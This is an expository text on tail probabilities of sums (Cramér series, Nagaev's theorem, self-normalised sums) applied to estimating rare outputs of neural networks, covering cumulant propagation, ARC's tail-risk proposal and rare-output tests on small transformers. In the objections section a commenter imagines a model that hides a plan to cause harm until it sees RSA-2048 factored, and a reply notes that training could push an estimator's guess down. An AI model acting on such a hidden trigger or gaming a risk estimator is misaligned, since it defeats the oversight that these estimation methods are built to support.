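Heavy tails of this kind also have a description in terms of cumulants. For light tails, the cumulant bound behind the Cramér series let κ_j grow about as fast as a factorial. Döring and colleagues name a weaker version after the Lithuanian probabilist Vytautas Statulevičius. A variable X with mean zero and variance one satisfies the Statulevičius condition if, for some γ ≥ 0 and Δ > 0,

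|κ_j(X)| ≤ (j!)^(1+γ)/Δ^(j−2) for all j ≥ 3

If γ is positive, X may be heavy-tailed, but the cumulants still limit its tail. The condition holds for some Δ exactly when the average of

exp(δ·|X|^(1/(1+γ)))

is finite for some δ > 0, which is known as Linnik's condition. The link runs through the moments. If the tail is exp(−y^α), the m-th moment grows roughly like (m!)^(1/α), up to a factor exponential in m, so 1/α corresponds to 1 + γ. A γ of 1 therefore means tails like exp(−√y), and a γ of 3 means tails like exp(−y^(1/4)).

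Under this condition the tail is again the Gaussian tail times the exponential of a Cramér-type correction, but only for x up to a constant times

Δ^(1/(1+2γ))

For a sum, Δ is proportional to √n, so with α = 1/(1+γ) this scale is again n^(α/(2(2−α))). *Moderate deviations via cumulants* dates the result to a 1978 paper by Rudzkis, Saulis and Statulevičius.

The exponent in the critical scale comes from counting how many cumulants the earlier theorem can use. With s controlled cumulants, that theorem reaches about √s standard deviations, and it requires s to be at most 2Δ². Among the first s cumulants, the extra factor (j!)^γ has at most the effect of reducing Δ to about Δ/s^γ, so s can be about Δ^(2/(1+2γ)). The critical scale is the square root of this, Δ^(1/(1+2γ)).

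The exponent of Δ is sharp, but the constants are very conservative. The guaranteed distance is (1/6)·(Δ/√18)^(1/(1+2γ)), which is only 0.48 standard deviations for γ = 1 and Δ = 100. With γ = 1, reaching x = 6 requires a Δ of about 200,000, or roughly 40 billion contributions if Δ equals √n.

When γ is at least 1, and α therefore at most 1/2, a single large contribution dominates the tail before skewness matters, so Cramér corrections do not help. When α is above 1/2, the first few terms of the Cramér series help between n^(1/6) and the crossover. The skewness limit and the crossover grow as the same power of n only when α = 1/2, the case in which Chen and colleagues proved the n^(1/6) range.

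For an upper limit that holds at every distance, Döring and colleagues prove, under a slight variant of the condition and up to a constant factor, that

P(X ≥ x) ≤ exp(−¼·min(x², (x·Δ)^α))

The two terms in the minimum are the exponents of the two routes.

### Power-law tails

Many real quantities, such as insurance claims, have tails that fall like a power, P(X > y) ≈ c/y^p. If p is above 2 the variance is finite and the central limit theorem holds. The single-contribution probability is then

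n·P(X > x√n) ≈ c·n^(1−p/2)/x^p

At a fixed x this shrinks only like a power of n, so the Gaussian tail, which falls like exp(−x²/2), soon drops below it. Comparing exp(−x²/2) with n^(1−p/2) gives a crossover near

x = √((p−2)·ln n)

For p = 4, the boundary is 4.3 standard deviations with 10,000 contributions, 5.3 with a million and 6.4 with a billion, so it grows slowly as contributions are added.

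The theorem behind this is due to S. V. Nagaev, who published it in 1979 and dedicated it to his brother A. V. Nagaev. As Mikosch and Yslas (2019) state it in *Gumbel and Fréchet convergence of the maxima of independent random walks*, for x ≥ 1 the tail is

P(Z > x) ≈ (1 − Φ(x)) + n·P(X > x√n)

with a relative error that tends to zero as n grows. The theorem assumes that some moment of order slightly above two is finite, which also restricts the lower tail.

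Earlier results used moments instead of the shape of the tail and reached only distances of order √(ln n). S. V. Nagaev showed that if the average of |X|^s is finite for some s above 2, the Gaussian tail has a small relative error up to √((s/2−1)·ln n). R. Michel improved this to √((s−2)·ln n). Fernando and Liverani's comparison gives the same distance for an Edgeworth expansion with k = s − 2 corrections. Power laws show that no larger distance is possible under the moment condition alone.

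This example tests the simple crossover formula on Student's t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, scaled to variance one. The distribution is symmetric, and its upper tail is close to 0.75/y⁴. For 10,000 such contributions, Nagaev's formula gives the following.

| x | Gaussian tail | 10,000 × the tail of one contribution | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.35 × 10⁻³ |
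| 4 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 5 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 6 | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 8 | 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ |

At x = 4.3 the Gaussian term is about 40 times the single-contribution term, and the two are equal at about 5.2. *Collective vs. individual behaviour for sums of i.i.d. random variables* (Berger, Birkner and Yuan, 2023) computes the next term, which adds (p−1)·ln ln n and a constant under the square root. For this example the formula gives 5.1. The paper also covers contributions with infinite variance. If p is below 2, the sum has no Gaussian limit, and every large deviation comes from a single contribution.

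Nagaev's formula converges slowly too. It assumes that one contribution covers the whole distance, although the others fluctuate by about one standard deviation of the sum and sometimes cover part of it. Averaging over these fluctuations raises the single-contribution term by about 40% at x = 6, so the true probability there is closer to 8 × 10⁻⁸. The correction shrinks like 1/x², but adding contributions does little to reduce it at the crossover, which moves out very slowly.

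The single-contribution term at x = 6 falls to 10% of the Gaussian tail when the sum has about 6 million of these contributions, which have four degrees of freedom. A sum of symmetric light-tailed contributions, each with excess kurtosis 1, needed 540 for a 10% error. With three degrees of freedom (p = 3), the number rises to about 10¹⁴.

### What nobody can see in a sample

In this example the tail of the sum at x = 6 depends on how often a single contribution exceeds 600 times its standard deviation. That happens with probability 6 × 10⁻¹², so even a billion sampled contributions would almost certainly not include one that large. The estimate rests on the assumption that the power law continues that far.

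Suppose instead that every contribution above 300 is replaced by 300. The probability of exceeding x = 6 falls to about 3 × 10⁻⁹, roughly 1/25 of its value without the cap. A sample of a million contributions has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including a value above 300, so we could almost never tell from it whether the cap exists.

Chong and Borovkov (2025), in *Large deviation probabilities for sums of censored random variables*, analyse caps of this sort. The motivating example is an insurer whose reinsurer pays the part of each month's claims above a fixed limit M. They let M grow with n, fast enough to stay well beyond the crossover. For thresholds noticeably below M, the cap makes no difference. To exceed a threshold between M and 2M, the sum needs two large contributions, between 2M and 3M it needs three, and so on. The probability that k contributions hit the cap is about (n·P(X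 > M))^k/k!. If it is 10⁻⁴ for one contribution, it is 5 × 10⁻⁹ for two. If the cap does not grow with n, the contributions are light-tailed and Cramér's theory applies again.

### Where neither formula works

For power laws, the single-contribution formula starts working where the Gaussian formula stops, but for stretched exponentials there is a gap between them. The gap again arises because the other contributions shift the sum by about √n. If one contribution of size y = x√n makes up most of the sum, a shift of √n changes its tail exponent y^α by about α·√n/y^(1−α). This change is negligible only when y is much larger than n^(1/(2−2α)), or equivalently when x is much larger than n^(α/(2(1−α))). Below that, the formula n·P(X > x√n) is too low by a growing factor.

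Mikosch and Yslas collect the boundaries for relative accuracy. Converted to standard deviations, they are as follows.

| Tail of one contribution | Gaussian tail accurate below about | Single-contribution formula accurate above about |
|---|---|---|
| Power law with p > 2 | √((p−2)·ln n) | √((p−2)·ln n) |
| Lognormal | ln n | ln n |
| exp(−y^α), α at most 1/2 | n^(α/(2(2−α))) | n^(α/(2(1−α))) |
| exp(−y^α), α above 1/2 | n^(1/6) | n^(α/(2(1−α))) |

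Except for power laws, "below" means smaller by a factor that grows with n, however slowly, and "above" means larger by such a factor. For α = 1/2 the gap runs from n^(1/6) to √n, or from 10 to 1,000 standard deviations for a million contributions. Rozovskii gave approximations for the gap that combine the Gaussian tail with a truncated Cramér series.

*Some results on probabilities of moderate deviations* (Li, Miao and Qi, 2022) quotes an exact criterion, due to Eichelsbacher and Löwe, for logarithmic accuracy. The moderate deviation principle, with its exponent −x²/2, holds for a range of x exactly when ln(n·P(|X| > x√n)) divided by x² tends to minus infinity. This means that the probability of a single contribution producing the deviation must be negligible even on the logarithmic scale. For a power law, the condition fails as soon as x is of order √(ln n).

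### Dividing by the observed spread

Statisticians often do not know the true standard deviation, so they divide the sum by an estimate from the same data. The self-normalised sum is S/V, where V² is the sum of the squared contributions. Student's t-statistic is an increasing function of S/V. For large n, V is close to √n, so S/V and Z are usually close.

The tails of S/V stay Gaussian under much weaker conditions than those of the raw sum. Qi-Man Shao proved in 1999 that if the third moment is finite, the ratio of the tail of S/V to the Gaussian tail tends to one for x small compared with n^(1/6). Sang and Ge (2018), in *Further Refinement of Self-normalized Cramér-type Moderate Deviations*, quote the general version, in which a finite moment of order 2 + δ, with δ at most 1, gives the range n^(δ/(4+2δ)). For the raw sum, moderate-deviation expansions over a range that grows like a power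 of n require Linnik's condition, as *Self-normalized Cramér type moderate deviations for stationary sequences and applications* (2020) notes, and no power law satisfies that condition.

The reason is that a huge contribution raises V along with S. Pick out one contribution X and write S′ and V′ for the sum and spread of the others. If S/V is at least x, then

S′ ≥ √(x²−1) · V′

whatever the value of X. At x = 6, one contribution of any size can lower the requirement on the others only from 6 to 5.92, which makes the Gaussian probability about 1.7 times larger. Jing and colleagues used this step in their 2003 proof, and Sang and Ge reuse it.

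Self-normalising does not remove the effect of skewness. Wang (2005), in *Limit Theorems for Self-normalized Large Deviation*, showed that with a finite fourth moment the Gaussian tail must be multiplied by

exp(−κ3·x³/(3√n))

for x up to order n^(1/6). For the raw sum the factor was exp(+κ3·x³/(6√n)), so the correction has the opposite sign and is twice as large. With positively skewed data, the Gaussian is therefore too high for the upper tail of S/V. With skewness 1, a 10% error at x = 6 takes about 520,000 contributions, compared with 130,000 for the raw sum.

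Later work covers more statistics. Liu, Shao and Wang (2013), in *Self-normalized Cramér type moderate deviations for the maximum of sums*, prove a similar result for the largest of the running sums and show that a finite third moment is the best possible condition. *Refined Cramér Type Moderate Deviation Theorems for General Self-normalized Sums* (2021) treats the raw and self-normalised cases together and extends the results to dependent data.

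S/V is often the right quantity for a hypothesis test, where the aim is to tell whether the mean differs from zero given how noisy the data are. S itself matters when the loss depends on the sum, as it does for an insurer who wants to know whether total claims will exceed its reserves, or for someone worried about a language model that has an extreme reaction to one rare trigger. Suppose one claim pushes the total 10 standard deviations above its mean while the other claims are typical. S/√n is then about 10, but the same claim has raised V to about 10√n. S/V is therefore about 1, an ordinary value for the test statistic, even though the insurer still has to pay the claim.

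## What plays the part of the number of contributions in a neural network?

The first candidate is the width of the network. A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs y₁, …, y_n of the n neurons in the layer below by its own weights and adds them up:

z = w₁·y₁ + w₂·y₂ + … + w_n·y_n

The neuron's output is the result of applying a fixed nonlinear function, called the activation function, to z. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The width n is the number of neurons per layer, so in a network of width 256, each z is a sum of 256 contributions.

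These contributions have unequal weights and may depend on one another, so z need not behave like a sum of 256 independent terms. The effective number of contributions is the number n of independent terms whose sum would have cumulants as small as those of z. In a trained network, this number can be far smaller than the width.

A sum has a tail only if something in it is random. Most of the theory of wide networks fixes the input and treats the weights as random, which describes a whole population of networks. The chance that one particular model gives a bad answer is a different quantity, because the model's weights are fixed and only its inputs vary. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study this second kind of randomness in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which tries to predict a network's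 behaviour from its weights instead of from samples. Their networks are untrained multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the plain kind described above. They draw the weights once from a Gaussian with variance 2/n, then use standard Gaussian inputs.

### How Gaussian is the input to one neuron?

For networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, Wu and colleagues prove that the third and fourth cumulants of z are at most of order 1/n, and the fifth and sixth at most of order 1/n². The skewness of a sum of n independent, identically distributed terms shrinks only like 1/√n. The third cumulant shrinks faster in the network because the weights have random signs. The third cumulant of a weighted sum of independent terms contains the cubes of the weights, and the positive and negative cubes mostly cancel. The fourth cumulant contains the fourth powers, which are all positive and so don't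 cancel.

In a single layer, suppose the y's are independent ReLU outputs of standard Gaussian inputs, so each has skewness 1.64 and excess kurtosis 2.41. If the weights are Gaussian, z has a skewness of typical size 6.4/n, positive or negative, and an excess kurtosis of about 7.2/n. At width n = 256, these are 0.025 and 0.028.

This z has the skewness of a sum of about 4,400 equally weighted ReLU outputs, but the excess kurtosis of a sum of only 85. The effective number of contributions therefore depends on which cumulant is used, and the smaller number is the greater concern. It is a third of the width because Gaussian weights are uneven, so some neurons contribute much more than others.

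The cubic term in the exponent of the tail is now of order x³/n and the quartic term of order x⁴/n. The Gaussian tail should therefore hold up to about n^(1/4) standard deviations, or 4 at width 256, as it does for symmetric contributions. At x = 5 in the single-layer example, the quartic term is 0.73 and the cubic term is about 0.52 in absolute value. The true tail is then roughly 1.2 times the Gaussian one if the skewness is negative and 3.5 times if it is positive.

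These bounds treat each cumulant order separately, and their constants may grow with the order, so they don't give the single bound on all cumulants (the Δ of the earlier theorems) that would guarantee a Cramér series. We should not expect such a bound with polynomial activations, because z is then a polynomial in Gaussian variables and becomes heavy-tailed once its degree exceeds two. A ReLU network's output has a light tail because it grows at most in proportion to the length of the input.

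### Cumulant propagation

Wu and colleagues estimate the average output of such a network without running it on any input. Their method, cumulant propagation, carries an approximate description of the distribution from layer to layer in the form of joint cumulants, which extend covariance to larger groups of neurons. There is one number for every pair of neurons, every triple, and so on up to groups of K. At the input these are known exactly, because a standard Gaussian has variances of one and all its other cumulants are zero.

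With K = 2, each layer takes three steps:

1. Multiply the means and covariances of the y's by the weights to get the means and covariances of the z's. This step is exact.
2. Treat each z as a Gaussian with the mean and variance just found, and compute the mean and variance of its output with a one-dimensional integral.
3. For each pair of neurons, multiply the covariance of their z's by the average slope of the activation function at each of the two. For ReLU, the average slope is the probability that z is positive.

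After the last layer, the method returns the estimated mean. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* treats this alternation as an example of a general pattern, in which an exact step of the computation is followed by a simplification that keeps the description from growing too large.

The first weighted sum is exactly Gaussian because the inputs are. Its mean is zero and its variance is about 2, so the ReLU outputs have a mean of about 0.56 and a variance of about 0.68. The second layer's z's already differ from one another, because the mean of each is 0.56 times the sum of that neuron's weights, and that sum is random in size and sign.

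Larger K adds more cumulants, such as the 17 million third-order ones at width 256, many of which are duplicates. The activation step uses a Hermite expansion, which writes the activation function as a series of polynomials suited to a Gaussian. The k-th coefficient is the function's average k-th derivative. A combinatorial formula expresses each cumulant of the outputs in terms of these coefficients and the cumulants of the z's. The method keeps the terms large enough to matter at the chosen K.

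The formula for the covariance of two outputs is a power series in the covariance of their z's. For two different neurons, that covariance is of order 1/√n, so the first term is enough. For a neuron paired with itself, it is the variance, which does not shrink, so the later terms stay significant and the method computes these repeated-neuron terms directly, as in step 2. For odd K, the method also tracks one number that summarises the cumulants of order K + 1. When Wu and colleagues removed both the direct computation and this extra number, the error no longer fell as the network became wider.

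### Width, depth and the error

Wu and colleagues prove that, for polynomial activations at fixed depth, estimating the output with cumulants up to order K gives a mean squared error of order 1/n^K. In experiments with ReLU networks, the error scaled the same way at large widths, but at small widths a higher K sometimes increased it. When the required mean squared error is of order 1/n² or smaller, the fastest version of the method needs n times less computation than sampling to reach the same error, up to a constant factor.

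This guarantee is about absolute error. At K = 3 and width 256, the typical error is of order 256^(−3/2), or 0.00024 before constants. As with the remainder of the Edgeworth expansion, an error bound of that size is not useful for an event with probability 10⁻⁶, even if the estimate happens to be good.

Depth works against width. Wu and colleagues conjecture that, for a network with L hidden layers, the mean squared error relative to the variance of the output is at most a constant times

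(L/n)^K

In tests at width 256 with 2 to 12 hidden layers, the error did grow roughly like L^K at the larger depths. If the conjecture holds, n/L replaces n in the error, so the approximation would be no more accurate for a network 4,096 wide with 64 layers than for one 256 wide with 4.

The error of sampling does not grow with depth, so the advantage of cumulant propagation shrinks as networks get deeper. At width 256, the faster versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In running time, the current code is often slower than sampling. *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32* (Henry, 2026), an entry in an ARC contest, addresses the problem of depth. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* lists networks whose depth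 grows in proportion to their width as an open problem.

### The rare-event test

Wu and colleagues created a rare event by replacing the last ReLU of a four-layer network with a threshold function, which outputs 1 if its input z exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that z exceeds 3. The networks were 256 wide, with three ReLU layers before the threshold. They used 205 random networks and sorted the probabilities into seven groups, each covering a factor of ten.

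The method ran with K = 3. For a threshold, the Hermite terms that it keeps at this order amount to

P(z > 3) ≈ 1 − Φ(x) + φ(x) · { s·(x² − 1)/6 + k·(x³ − 3x)/24 }

where x is the distance from the estimated mean of z to 3 in standard deviations, and s and k are the estimated skewness and excess kurtosis of z. This is the Edgeworth expansion with two corrections, except that the term in s² is missing. In an ordinary skewed sum that term would be as large as the one in k. Here s² is of order 1/n², so dropping it costs little.

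Wu and colleagues compared this with sampling at a similar amount of computation, which paid for N = 5,695 samples, and with three other baselines:

- Gaussian extrapolation estimates the mean and variance of z from samples and uses the Gaussian tail.
- Cumulant extrapolation also estimates the third cumulant from samples, then applies the Hermite formula to the threshold.
- The last baseline always answers zero.

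For probabilities below 1/N, cumulant propagation did best, followed by cumulant extrapolation, Gaussian extrapolation, always estimating zero, and plain sampling. Sampling did worse than always estimating zero because it nearly always returned zero but occasionally returned 1/N, which is far too high. At probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N, cumulant propagation had a relative error under 30%, which plain sampling would need more than six million samples to match. Cumulant propagation beat every baseline until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/N. At sufficiently low probabilities, no method did much better than estimating zero.

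The ranking fits what the earlier formulas predict. Gaussian extrapolation gave similar errors when the mean and variance came from cumulant propagation, so its main fault was leaving out the higher cumulants. Cumulant extrapolation includes the skewness, but with 5,695 samples the sampling error of a skewness is √(6/5695), or about 0.03, which is as large as the typical skewness in the single-layer example.

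The distance from a neuron's mean to the threshold of 3, measured in standard deviations, varies between neurons. In the limit of infinite width, the last z has a standard deviation of about 0.9 over inputs, and its mean varies from neuron to neuron with a standard deviation of about 1.1. The threshold is x = 3.4 standard deviations above the mean for a neuron with an average mean, and 4.6 for a neuron whose mean is one standard deviation lower. The table converts the tested probabilities to distances under a Gaussian.

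| Probability | Compared with 1/N | Gaussian distance x | x/√n at width 256 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | equal | 3.6 | 0.22 | Plain sampling is about as bad as zero |
| 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 times lower | 4.6 | 0.29 | Cumulant propagation errs by less than 30% |
| 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 times lower | 5.5 | 0.34 | Its lead over the baselines has about ended |

If n is the width, this whole range is in the moderate regime, on both sides of the boundary at n^(1/4) = 4. An Edgeworth-type formula should then work well at the near end of the range and get worse toward the far end, which is what happened.

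We can also use the size of the errors to estimate the effective number of contributions. If z had no skewness and an excess kurtosis of 0.045, the formula would be about 27% too low at 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ and 66% too low at 1.8 × 10⁻⁸, counting only leading powers of x. A sum of about 50 equally weighted ReLU outputs has that kurtosis. This estimate is rough because the test results don't include the kurtosis, but it suggests that even a random network 256 wide has an effective number well below 256. With n = 50, the tested distances are between half and three quarters of √n, where it would be better to use several terms of the Cramér series or the full rate function.

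### Shared causes

Random networks are a favourable case, because no structure makes the contributions depend on one another. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of how much independence can help. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If they are independent, the probability of all three is 10⁻¹⁸, and about three million samples are enough to estimate it, whereas direct sampling would need around 10¹⁸. But if one feature of the input triggers all three conditions, the true probability can be as high as 10⁻⁶, a trillion times the estimate.

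Neurons in a network usually have shared causes, since every neuron in a layer takes its input from the same layer below. How much harm these causes do depends on the weights. For example, a single feature of the input might slightly affect 256 outputs, giving every pair a correlation of 0.01. With random weights, the feature's effects mostly cancel, and it accounts for about 1% of the variance of z. With equal weights, its effects add up and it accounts for 72%.

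If that feature is present in one input in a thousand and the weights are equal, z jumps by about 27 standard deviations whenever the feature appears. The effective number of contributions is then close to one, however wide the layer is, and the Gaussian tail is useless at any distance of interest. Random weights reduce the jump to about 3 standard deviations, which still matters at the distances in the rare-event test. The networks of Wu and colleagues had no such features because their inputs were Gaussian.

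### Gaussian near, wrong further out, Gaussian again

Checking the Gaussian at distances where samples are plentiful can fail to detect this kind of dependence. Tsirelson (2012), in *Moderate deviations on different scales*, constructed counterexamples from bounded, symmetric contributions whose correlation vanishes quickly as they get further apart in the sequence. For any finite set of ranges in the moderate regime, there is such a sequence whose sums have the Gaussian exponent −x²/2 outside those ranges and a far larger tail inside them.

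The sequence is made of stretches of random length, each with one random sign. In a stretch of length τ, roughly the first √τ contributions carry that sign and have size τ^(−β), where β is small or zero. The rest are zero. The probability that the stretch containing a given moment is longer than k is exp(−k^α), where α is also small.

A stretch that both begins and ends within the n terms is too short to matter. A stretch that begins inside the sum can run on far past its end, however, and such a stretch may add up to n^(1−2β), all with the same sign. Reaching x standard deviations this way is more likely than reaching it through many small shifts once x exceeds n^u, where

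u = α/(2(1 − α − 2β))

Beyond x = n^v, with v = 1/2 − 2β, even the longest stretch cannot reach the threshold, and the Gaussian exponent returns.

With α = 0.15 and β = 0.05, u is 0.1 and v is 0.4. For a million contributions, ignoring constants, the Gaussian exponent is right up to about 4 standard deviations, wrong between about 4 and 250, and right again up to about 1,000. A test at 3 standard deviations would not reveal the error. Knowing the large-deviation behavior would not reveal it either, because Tsirelson's sums have an ordinary rate function that is close to a²/2 for small a.

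The failure is also worse than the loss of relative accuracy beyond n^(1/6), because even the logarithm of the probability is wrong inside the bad range. No one has shown that networks behave like this, but a language model also produces long runs of output under one persistent cause, such as the topic of a conversation. The example shows that good agreement at one distance does not guarantee good agreement at the next.

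### What training changes

Training adjusts the weights to pick up features that help with the network's task, so it tends to align them with shared causes. This alignment removes the cancellation that keeps the cumulants of a random network small.

ARC takes a similar view. Cumulant propagation starts from a Gaussian and tracks the lowest-order deviations from it, but in a trained network specific higher-order deviations can become much more important. Raising K enough to include them is impractical because the compute needed grows like n^K even for the faster version. Detecting an event that shows up only in the twentieth cumulant would take too much compute at any realistic width.

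Wu and colleagues saw a possible sign of the problem when they trained a student network of width 8 to imitate a random teacher network of width 16, using gradient descent on the error that cumulant propagation predicted. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training with the same amount of computation. One reason they suggest is that the method has good guarantees only for random networks. But the networks were also very narrow, and the method's estimates are biased in a way that estimates from sampling are not, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of training.

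ARC proposes to remedy this by giving the estimator "advice" about which higher-order deviations to track and updating the advice at each training step. In *Competing with sampling*, the advice is an explanation of the network's structure, which may be as long as the list of weights and as unreadable to people. A separate algorithm would build this explanation during training, using no more than about as much compute as the training itself. ARC expects this to be much harder than the random case.

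One idea is to describe the trained weights as a random draw from a more structured distribution, so that the structure accounts for the deviations that matter and the rest can be treated as random. ARC does not think this works quite as stated. If the network begins by computing a one-way function of its own weights (easy to compute but hard to reverse), the estimator may need a short description of the result, which a description of the weights does not readily provide.

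## How well have distributions fitted to a language model's activations predicted its rare outputs?

Distributions fitted to the activations of trained language models have so far predicted rare outputs poorly. In tests on small models, a Gaussian fit was barely better than guessing the same probability for every output. A less restrictive fit did better, but methods that search for inputs that trigger the output predicted better than both.

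### The proposal

Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) described the general idea in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024). He imagines an AI engineering assistant and a second program, a catastrophe detector, which outputs 1 if a suggested action would cause large-scale harm. The goal is to estimate the probability that the detector outputs 1 when the assistant's inputs come from a given distribution. Red teams, who search for inputs that make a model misbehave, can't estimate this probability if such inputs are too rare to find.

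If the detector is also a neural network, the assistant and the detector form one longer network. Xu proposes to approximate the distribution of its activations (the numbers it computes at each layer) one layer at a time. In the simplest version, every layer's approximation is Gaussian, essentially as in cumulant propagation with K = 2, and the last one gives an estimate of the probability that the detector outputs 1.

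Another version treats the activations as a sum of many features that vary independently. Suppose the detector flags an action only if it is extreme in 20 directions at once, and each direction's feature is active on one input in a hundred. Assuming independence, we can estimate the probability of a flag as 10⁻⁴⁰, even though no search would ever find such an input.

Xu sees a problem with the natural criterion for choosing these features: it is an average over the distribution, so it favors features that describe typical inputs. A "lethality" feature could be crucial for predicting catastrophes but barely improve the fit.

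### Objections and replies

The most serious objection in the comments on the essay concerned independence. One commenter imagined a model that plans to cause harm once someone factors RSA-2048, a number whose factors would break a common form of encryption. The model runs several checks on whether the news is real. Genuine news would pass all of them, so the checks have a shared cause. Treating them as independent would make the estimated probability that they all pass too low, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of checks. The commenter expected such shared causes to be fairly common, because networks often combine many pieces of evidence for a single cause.

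The same commenter worried about estimates that are too high. A model might write fake bioweapon instructions for a novel but never real ones, and an estimator that can't tell the two apart would overestimate the risk. In its reply, ARC accepted the argument and agreed that the whole plan was not very likely to work out as hoped.

Another commenter compared the proposal to certified robustness, which propagates guaranteed bounds through a network layer by layer. Those bounds tend to become too wide to be useful. ARC replied that it wants a best guess, which need not get wider at every layer. It acknowledged that it is hard to know whether a best guess is reasonable, especially after someone has trained the model to make that guess small.

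Tracking the correlations between all pairs of layers could also take more compute than training the model. ARC again proposed tracking only the correlations that training selected. Another commenter doubted that the method could handle a detector that reasons in many steps, because choosing one word at a time is an abrupt operation that a smooth distribution describes badly. ARC thought that most of the difficulty would already arise in a single pass through the network.

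Xu himself raised another problem in an appendix. Suppose a network computes a complicated yes-or-no function of its input, computes it again in the next layer, and outputs 1 if the two answers agree, which they always do. A layer-by-layer model that doesn't retain how the first answer was computed treats the two answers as independent coin flips and estimates the probability of a 1 as one half.

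### The test on small transformers

Wu and Hilton (2024) made the problem measurable in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, which they presented at ICLR in 2025.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well that token would continue the text. Wu and Hilton always took the token with the highest logit as the output, so the only randomness is in the input. They asked how often the model would output a given target token.

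The experiments used three transformers (the standard architecture for language models) with 1, 2 and 4 layers. Each had activations of 512 numbers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. The inputs came from eight distributions, including hexadecimal strings, fragments of Python code that end in a colon, English words in random order, and capital letters after "He screamed:". Every distribution drew its tokens independently, and the inputs were 21 to 34 tokens long.

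To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion, from each distribution. They then picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, or all the tokens in that range in the two cases with fewer than 256. Each estimation method could use about 2¹⁶ model calls, or 65,536. With that many calls, plain sampling would produce even the most likely targets less than once on average. Wu and Hilton developed the methods on four distributions, then tested them unchanged on the other four, where the results were similar.

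### A Gaussian fit to the logit gap

The simplest method, Gaussian Logit Difference, records the target's logit minus the highest logit on each sampled input, which is negative unless the target has the highest logit. It fits a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ to these differences and estimates the target's probability as the Gaussian's tail probability above zero, which is x = −μ/σ standard deviations above the mean. For probabilities of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹, x is between 4.3 and 6.0.

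Wu and Hilton did not use the Gaussian tail directly. Their formula was

exp(−(a·μ/(σ + ε))² + b) + c

and they chose a, b, c and ε to make the error as small as possible over the target tokens of each distribution. A pure Gaussian exponent has a = 1/√2 and ε = 0. The free constants can stretch the distance and rescale the probability, so the method gets a good deal of help from the true answers. If it still fails, the distance x must be a poor guide to which tokens are rarer than others.

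There was never a strong theoretical reason to expect the gap to be Gaussian, because the central limit theorem applies to sums and the highest logit is a maximum over tens of thousands of numbers.

### Quadratic Logit Decomposition

The other fit uses the 512 activations just before the logits, and each logit is a weighted sum of them. Quadratic Logit Decomposition first whitens the activations, which means changing coordinates so that each has variance one and no two are correlated. It then finds the shortest whitened vector for which the target gets the highest logit. Under a Gaussian, the exponent at any point is minus half the squared length, so the shortest vector is the most likely of those that give the target the highest logit. The moderate deviation principle gives the same point.

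The method splits each sampled activation into a component along this direction and a remainder. The two are uncorrelated, and the method treats them as independent. It can therefore pair every component with every remainder, so the 65,536 samples yield 4.3 billion synthetic activations. The estimate is the fraction of these for which the target is the model's top output. Counting them is fast because, for each remainder, the component values that make the target the top output form a single interval.

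How much this helps depends on how the two parts share the work. In Wu and Hilton's illustration, both parts are Gaussian and the event has probability p:

| How the two parts contribute | Samples needed, roughly | For p = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | p^(−1/2) | 32,000 |
| One counts twice as much as the other | p^(−5/9) | 100,000 |
| Only one matters | 1/p | 1,000,000,000 |

With an equal split, the budget of 65,536 covers even the rarest targets, but at two to one it no longer does.

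The decomposition makes a weaker assumption than the Gaussian fit because it keeps each part's sampled distribution, whatever its shape. But it assumes the parts are independent, which can make the estimate wrong. If some inputs make both parts large at once, with random signs, the parts are uncorrelated but their extremes coincide, and the estimate will typically be too low. If one kind of input produces extremes in the first part and another kind produces them in the second, the method combines extremes that never occur together, and the estimate will typically be too high.

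### Searching by tilting

Wu and Hilton compared the two fits with importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the target more likely and then reweights the results to correct for the change. Both of their versions of importance sampling use exponential tilting, as do the proofs behind the Cramér series.

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling multiplies the probability of each input by exp(M/T), where M is the target's logit on that input and T is adjustable. This is a tilt of 1/T applied to the logit. The method samples from the tilted distribution with a random walk that replaces one input token at a time, using gradients to propose replacements that raise the logit.

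Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling tilts the token distribution at each position separately, giving more weight to tokens that raise the target's logit more on average. If the logit were a sum of independent effects, one per token, this would be the same as tilting the distribution of the whole sum.

In the theory, one tilts the distribution and then approximates the result by a Gaussian. With a language model, one can instead run the model on the tilted inputs and count how often it produces the target output, which requires no assumption about the distribution's shape. But the estimate is zero if the search finds no inputs that produce the target.

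### The Itakura–Saito loss

If the true probability is p and the estimate is q, the Itakura–Saito loss is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The Itakura–Saito loss depends only on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate q, so a given relative error gives the same loss at a probability of 10⁻⁹ as at 10⁻⁵. The loss is larger for underestimates than for overestimates. It is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high.

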